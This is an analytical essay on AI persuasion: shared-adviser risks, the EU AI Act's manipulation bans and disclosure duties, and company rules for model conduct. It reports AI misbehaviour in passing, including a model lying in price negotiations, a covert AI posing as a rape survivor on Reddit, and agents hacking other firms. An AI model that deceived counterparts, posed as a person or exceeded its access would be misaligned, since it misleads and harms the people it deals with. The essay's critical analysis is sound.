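Imagine that 101 neighbours vote on whether a proposed flood wall would protect their street. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. Now suppose that all 101 follow an adviser that is right 95% of the time. Each neighbour is much more likely to vote correctly, yet the majority is now wrong one time in 20 instead of one time in 50.

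Real neighbours read the same newspapers and copy each other, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the first figure overstates their accuracy. Even so, the example shows how advice can be good for each person who takes it and bad for the group. No neighbour has a reason to ignore an adviser that is right so often, and none of them would notice the loss to the group.

The neighbours will find out if the flood wall fails, but a mistake in ethics may never become so obvious. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery, and the Quaker meetings that received it declined to act. The Quakers eventually condemned slaveholding, partly because some of them kept objecting. An adviser trained on the respectable opinion of 1688 might have answered the four men so patiently and well that they gave up. It would have meant no harm, and no experiment could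 have shown that it was wrong.

Training could make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a company wants to improve its model's moral reasoning and asks philosophers to grade its arguments. The model will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, even if they are wrong. The company could also penalise the model when it earns high grades by arguing for provably false conclusions. But this is possible only where someone can prove the answer, and a model that learned to be careful about those questions might be less careful about what people owe to animals or future generations.

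Benevolence may make shared mistakes harder to catch, because people relax with an adviser that has no wish to exploit them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will trust an AI because trusting it has served them well, so it is a mistake to picture a salesman at work. On this view, the main question will be whether people notice when something is off. The post is about an AI that lies, but the point applies at least as well to one that believes what it says. If the adviser has been right about Maya's pension, her boiler and her mother's medicines, she will probably not investigate at length when it tells her what she owes her brother.

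One could fairly call this deference rather than persuasion. Governments have long depended on technical experts with biases, and democracies have survived. But the experts usually disagree, and ministers can usually follow enough of the argument to choose between them. With one adviser, the public disagreement would disappear. A benevolent adviser would therefore have a reason to hold back on moral questions even when it was confident. It could give the best case for several answers and say which one it favours only if asked.

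### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

An adviser that could persuade anyone of anything may be impossible. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to influence than most of us think. 80,000 Hours summarises his view as being that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers and advertisers is very difficult and almost never changes public opinion much. In his view, people if anything trust others too little.

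Mercier's explanation is that communication survives only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, describe the result as "open vigilance". People are open to good arguments and trustworthy sources, but they check whether a claim is plausible and the speaker credible. They readily change their minds about trivial things but resist when a belief matters to them. The conspiracy experiments fit this pattern, since the beliefs that mattered most to people changed least.

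Mercier's theory is compatible with AI being very persuasive when it has good arguments. It is less reassuring about bad arguments, since Hackenburg's listeners rarely noticed inaccurate claims. Vigilance that evolved for conversations with other people may work poorly against a system that can produce a plausible fact to support any claim.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but speed matters less in most areas of life. They argue that in some of these areas, the outcome depends so much on chance that people already do nearly as well as anyone could. They also point out that participants in persuasion tests lose little or nothing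 by being persuaded. If a chatbot gets someone to agree about a policy or give a £20 bonus to charity, that does not show it could talk him into something dangerous.

Later evidence leaves this prediction largely untested. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) concluded from Hackenburg's experiments that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". But the participants risked at most £1, and most of the change in their opinions had faded within months. Sabour and colleagues got many people to choose harmful options, but only in hypothetical decisions. No ethical experiment could test whether an AI can persuade people to ruin themselves, so direct evidence may come only after real people have been harmed.

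The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned a more basic assumption of Bostrom's, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine and people to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but cannot make the mouse do what it wants.

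These arguments make an adviser that could persuade anyone look unlikely, at least for now. But the worries about it also apply to less persuasive systems. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of talking someone into a bad decision each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People may grow more suspicious after a bad experience, which would lower this figure, but they have few reasons to suspect an adviser they trust.

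A slight influence on many people can also decide something that affects everyone. The US presidential election of 2000 was decided by 537 votes in Florida. If a million of that state's voters had consulted the same adviser, and it had moved one in a thousand of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by 2,000 votes, even though Mercier could truthfully say that the adviser had persuaded hardly anybody.

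Few elections are that close, and newspapers, churches and unions have always influenced voters too. But those influences partly cancel out because they push in different directions. A single adviser's slant, even if slight and well meant, would push all its users the same way.

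## The EU's ban on manipulative AI and the companies' own rules

The European Union has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025, and the main AI companies have written rules of their own. Most of these rules target hidden or dishonest influence, and the EU ban applies only if serious harm is likely. A system that outmanoeuvres people openly, or harms each of them only slightly, therefore breaks few of these rules.

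### What Article 5 bans

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now bans nine practices. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists harmful manipulation first. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that applies certain techniques, but only if these distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions and make significant harm reasonably likely. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition, but the courts have final authority to interpret the law.

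The ban covers only techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the other two added. Without those additions, the law would not have covered the kinds of manipulation seen in the laboratory and on Reddit.

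The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example if a system learned to manipulate people in training because it worked. Courts therefore do not need to decide whether a machine has intentions. A chatbot that invents a fact by accident is generally not using a deceptive technique if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody is using it for something as sensitive as health or elections.

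The technique must also have the aim or effect of substantially changing behaviour. Authorities will usually consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If a system tailors its messages to one person, authorities can consider that person's reaction instead.

The ban applies only if the system appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed choice, so that they choose something they otherwise would not have. In the European Commission's interpretation, an informed choice requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting one's behaviour. Few people who chat with an AI know how it might be affecting them, so a strict authority could find impaired decisions almost everywhere.

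The EU's ban applies only to manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the person manipulated. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must also be significant, so an AI agent that tricked a million buyers out of $10 each might escape the ban despite taking $10 million in total.

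This requirement also separates the law from the philosophers' theories, which all allow that manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Someone who had not asked for such help could reasonably object, but Article 5 would not protect them.

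### Vulnerable people and lawful persuasion

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a substantial change in behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may already be less able to make one. The European Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

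The list of vulnerabilities is short. Extreme poverty counts, and heavy debt or temporary unemployment may too. Loneliness isn't on the list, because anyone can be lonely, so a companion app that exploited it could be prohibited only under the general ban on manipulation. A tenant who has to find a flat by Friday is in a weak position, but probably not in a "specific" economic situation unless she is also poor, in debt or out of work.

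The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as being open about what the system is for, giving relevant and accurate information, and helping people judge it for themselves. Appeals to emotion are acceptable within these limits. A language course that openly uses subliminal techniques with the learner's consent is not manipulative. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, but it is manipulative to secretly read customers' emotions and offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

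The Commission's description of persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties" is too narrow. When Ruth shows Daniel the service records to get a higher price, she is persuading him rationally even though their interests conflict. The narrow description makes little legal difference, because conduct that falls short of ideal persuasion is legal under Article 5 unless it meets every condition of the ban.

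### What changed in 2026

Nobody could enforce the ban under the Act for the ban's first 18 months. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect the same day.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those bans, and the duty to disclose AI |
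| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, and machine-readable marks on the output of older systems |

Article 50(1) requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) includes AI agents among the systems covered. In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that it did not affect the August changes. In July the European Commission approved the text of its detailed *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, but the duty to disclose could apply before then.

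Breaking the disclosure rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. In each case, the limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a negotiating agent that a small firm builds on someone else's model. Many of these authorities were not ready in March 2026, when the European Parliamentary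 Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of contact points, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

Authorities also have little experience of the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most governments the Commission consulted saw no need yet to change the list of bans, partly because they had so few real cases to judge by. The first test of the Act's enforcement, which Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), was not about manipulation. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) describes an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. We can therefore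 only guess how authorities will interpret "significant harm" in a case of persuasion.

Other EU laws may matter sooner. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August the EU added ChatGPT to its list of digital services under stricter scrutiny. The largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks their design creates for society, even if no single user suffers significant harm.

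### What the companies tell their models

Company rules can cover conduct that the law does not, because a company can train its model to avoid even tricks that do little harm. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them.

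In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. The constitution says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their reason, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people at once.

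The disclosure test works well on Ruth's sigh about her lost Saturday, because adding "I'm telling you this so that you'll feel guilty enough to buy" would spoil the effect. A seller could say "I'm showing you the service records so that you'll trust the car" without weakening the appeal. The test does not require Claude to reveal everything. A negotiator can keep its client's lowest price secret and still be comfortable explaining how it is trying to influence the other side. The weakness is that the model applies the test to itself, so one that had learned to see nothing wrong with guilt trips would pass.

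Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts. If a user asks for a one-sided essay, Claude isn't lying by writing it, and whether it should help depends on the harm the essay might do. This is sensible, since otherwise students couldn't use Claude to prepare for a debate. But it means the rules are stricter when Claude speaks for itself than when it writes something for a person to send.

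OpenAI sets a similar limit in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the versions published in 2025, the assistant must not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. It may write political persuasion for a general audience, but not material meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. An AI assistant that acted like Breakey's Anna, who left out the facts that might have made Bob doubt her, would break the rule against hiding facts.

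OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities rather than conduct. Until April 2025, persuasion was one of the abilities the company measured before releasing a model. OpenAI dropped it because, it explained, the framework was for abilities that could cause severe, measurable and largely irreversible harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

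This is reasonable if persuasion does damage only when someone misuses it. It is less convincing if the ability itself gives a company power over its users, because the company should then at least know how persuasive its model is. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind called its approach exploratory. The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how hard manipulation is to measure, since results differed between subjects and countries.

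EU law now limits the effect of OpenAI's decision. The makers of the most advanced models have a duty to address large-scale risks, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The European Commission names harmful manipulation as one of these risks, so a company that sells such a model in Europe has to address it even if the company doesn't track it under its own framework.

### Three cases

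| Do the rules catch it? | EU ban on manipulation | EU duty to disclose AI | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest agent that wins better terms unnoticed | No | It must reveal that it is an AI, but not that it is the better negotiator | No |
| A truthful AI that wins by volume of claims | Probably not | It must reveal that it is an AI, but not why it is persuasive | Only if it hides what it is doing |
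| A covert AI with an invented life story | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes, if it deals with people directly | Yes, if the model knows that it is deceiving someone |

Suppose a bicycle shop's agent gets Daniel to pay $60 when a better negotiator would have paid $50. If the agent was honest, it used no forbidden technique. Inventing a rival buyer would be a forbidden technique, but losing $10 is hardly significant harm. Ordinary consumer law is more useful to Daniel here because it forbids traders to mislead consumers into purchases they would not otherwise have made and, as the European Commission points out, does not require the harm to be significant.

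If Ruth is selling her old bicycle, consumer law does not help Daniel, the buyer, because she is not a trader. The AI Act also exempts people from the duties of users when they use AI for purely personal purposes, though it still binds the company that supplied her agent. If Daniel also uses an agent, he may not learn that Ruth used one. The duty to disclose covers only systems that communicate directly with a person, according to *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

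Claude's constitution is stricter about the invented buyer. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied often in Zhu and colleagues' price negotiations, but it came out before the constitution's January text. Its record therefore doesn't show whether models follow the new rule, though it does show how much lying the rule would have to prevent. Daniel wouldn't get his $10 back under either the law or the constitution if the other agent simply negotiated better than his.

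The second case is the AI that out-persuaded champion debaters, on the assumption that all its claims are true. Giving people facts is the most legitimate kind of influence under all these rules. A critic could still call a flood of claims a manipulative technique if the number alone sways listeners. EU courts have also held, in consumer cases, that accurate information can mislead if someone presents it in a distorting way, as Daphne did with her true remarks about the closed shop. But changing someone's mind about a congestion charge would rarely cause the kind of harm needed for the ban to apply.

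If a campaign used the system in paid political advertising, a separate EU regulation would require it to label the advertisements and get people's explicit consent before using their data to target them. The regulation doesn't limit how good the campaign's arguments can be.

The third case resembles the Reddit account that posed as a rape survivor. The story is clearly a deceptive technique, and the Commission counts damage to people's opinions and beliefs as well as to their purchases, but harm is again the difficulty. The ban could apply if the story persuaded a reader to stop taking a medicine, but probably not if it only persuaded him to change his opinion and award a delta, even if he felt betrayed when he found out.

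The duty to disclose fits this case better because it applies whether or not anyone is harmed, but researchers might still avoid it. The Zurich researchers checked the replies before their accounts posted them, so a team like theirs could argue that people, not the AI, were communicating with the forum. Researchers might also rely on the Act's exemption for AI developed solely for science, although they would still have to follow the ethical standards of their profession.

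How well company rules work depends on what the model knows. Claude may play a character, but it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A model that believes it is writing fiction, or that its readers have agreed to be deceived, has no reason to refuse, and the Zurich team told its model that readers had consented. Only the company or the platform can see that one customer is writing as dozens of invented survivors.

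### Limiting the ability, its use or unequal access

DeepMind's threshold is a step towards limiting the ability itself, because it could lead the company to hold back a model before anyone misuses it. Limiting the ability is the only approach that deals with domination by an adviser that never misuses its power.

Free speech is a serious objection to restricting persuasive AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write short messages slowly, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, so a government could limit persuasive AI by capping the length and speed of its replies. Such a cap would treat all opinions alike, but it would stop people from getting as many true facts as they want on the grounds that facts might convince them, which is one of the worst reasons for restricting speech. Listeners, as well as speakers, have an interest in free speech.

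Restricting AI's persuasive abilities would also hinder innovation. DeepMind's mediator and the conspiracy conversations relied on the same abilities, so a developer who removed them would lose those benefits too, while people who wanted to manipulate others could download a model from somewhere with no such rule. These objections are strong against a general cap on persuasiveness, but much weaker against holding back a particular system, if one is ever built, that tests have shown can talk ordinary people into ruinous decisions.

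The EU ban, the duty to disclose and most company rules limit the use of the ability instead. They restrict the fraudster but not the mediator. The free-speech objection is that "manipulative" is vague enough for an official to apply it to any campaign he disliked. A charity might also drop a moving but truthful appeal because its lawyers were unsure. The European Commission has reduced this danger by telling authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, and the requirement of significant harm reduces it further. But these protections for speech also leave the rival buyer and the invented survivor outside the ban. Lowering the harm threshold would give officials more power over what people may say.

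Businesses object to the ban's uncertainty. The Future of Privacy Forum describes some of its conditions as highly subjective, and a start-up can't afford to have a lawyer review everything its chatbot might say. The exemption for pre-release research ends when the product goes on sale. The objection has some merit, but a firm that doesn't try to deceive its customers has little to fear from a rule this narrow.

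A bigger weakness of limits on use is that they can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach. The AI Office has set up one channel for complaints and another for whistleblowers. People who have been skilfully manipulated rarely complain, because they don't know it has happened. The whistleblowers' channel may matter more, since an AI company's staff can see what the company has told its model to do.

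Equalising access would mean giving everyone a good negotiating agent, or an AI that defends them against other people's persuasive AI. This approach best suits bargaining, where much of the harm comes from one side having a worse agent, and it restricts nobody's speech. It is more contentious in politics. If the state supplied every candidate with a persuasive AI, taxpayers would pay for arguments they reject, and officials would choose the model that produced those arguments. If the state limited how much persuasive AI a rich campaign could buy, it would restrict some speakers to help others. The US Supreme Court rejected that aim when it struck down limits on campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), although many European countries cap such spending.

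The innovation objection is that companies will invest less in improving agents if they have to give them away. A government could avoid this by buying agents for people at the market price, as it might buy textbooks, but it would then be paying for both sides of the arms race. Equal access also does nothing to prevent deception.

All the rules now in force target hidden tricks, which leaves a gap because AI's real advantage may lie in persuasion that people can see. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* makes this argument about negotiating agents. An older analysis of many studies found a correlation of only 0.059 between subliminal advertising and consumers' choices, which corresponds to about a third of one per cent of the variation in those choices. An AI doesn't need such methods when it can learn which arguments appeal to someone, flatter them, stress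 some facts over others and create a sense of urgency, all in messages that they read and understand.

A defender of the present rules could answer that this gap is deliberate, because people in a free society are allowed to be cleverer and better informed than each other and to win arguments as a result. This is a good answer for a single conversation or sale, but less good when one company's agent is slightly better than most people's in millions of sales, or when one adviser's slant reaches a whole electorate. In these cases the total effect can be large even though nobody is deceived or seriously harmed.

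Some rules could narrow the gap without requiring anyone to judge what is said. They could require companies to tell customers when they are getting a weaker agent than the company sells to others, and to publish tests of how persuasive their models are, as carmakers publish fuel consumption. They could also require assistants to disclose their instructions. These rules wouldn't stop a better agent from winning, but Daniel would know that he had the cheaper, weaker agent before he sent it to buy a bicycle.
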